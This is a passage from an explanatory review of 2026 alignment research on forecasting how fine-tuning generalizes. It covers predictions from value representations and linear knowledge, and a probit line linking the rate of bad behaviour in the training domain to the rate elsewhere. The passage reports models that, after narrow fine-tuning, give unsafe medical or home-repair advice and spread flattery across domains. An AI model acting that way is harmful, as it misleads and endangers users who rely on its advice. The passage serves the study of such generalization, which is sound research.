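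Chen and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time and measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually chose fewer misaligned answers, but it was unclear whether they also behaved better in open-ended conversations.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied a question closer to the choice between goals. They trained models on one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' adherence to 66 values taken from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. They then tried to predict these changes from how similar the values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values was almost no help, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the untrained model's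 activations when it applied the values did better, with a correlation of 0.45, though the highest possible for a measure of this kind was about 0.89.

That contrast is a problem for any argument that compares goals by how simple they sound in English, as most arguments about simple and complex goals do. Which goal a model learns depends on how it represents the goals, and even predictions based on examining its representations directly were only moderately accurate.

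Prediction works better for facts. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave arbitrary new labels to the answers to familiar questions. In one case, they replaced continents with animals, so that all cities on a continent shared an animal label. They fine-tuned models on some of the cities, without explaining the rule, and tested them on the others. Across 70 such relations, models generalized better when a weighted sum of their activations before fine-tuning was enough to recover the old answer. The correlation within each of 11 models was between 0.87 and 0.92. This measure of simplicity relative to pretraining predicts generalization very well, but it has not been tried on goals.

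A different kind of forecast uses a model's behaviour in the training domain to predict its behaviour elsewhere. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with many different settings. For each pair of domains, the rates of bad behaviour fell close to a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

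Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training domain, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate in another domain, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. In an invented example with $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs 31% of the time, and a model with a rate of 84% on medical advice would have a rate of 50% on home repairs.

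To test the line, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth. It typically accounted for 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% of the variation in flattery. Someone must first fine-tune several models to find the line and then measure the new model in its training domain, so the data alone are not enough to make the prediction. But once the line for a pair of domains is known, a developer can estimate a new model's behaviour in the second domain from its behaviour in the first.

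The line also shows that the usual ways of restraining a network have little effect on whether it learns a narrow or a general rule. Weight decay, which favours efficient solutions in the theory of grokking, hardly changed the slope, and neither did restricting fine-tuning to small changes in the weights. These restraints reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour mainly by weakening what the model learned in the training domain.

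Restricting the fine-tuning to the last three layers lowered the slope, so a model could learn the narrow behaviour well while showing less of it in other domains. In the experiments on bad medical advice, training a single layer well past the middle of the network had also sometimes produced a narrow solution, though a weak one. Flattery, however, spread to other domains about as strongly as it appeared in the training domain, whichever layers were trained.
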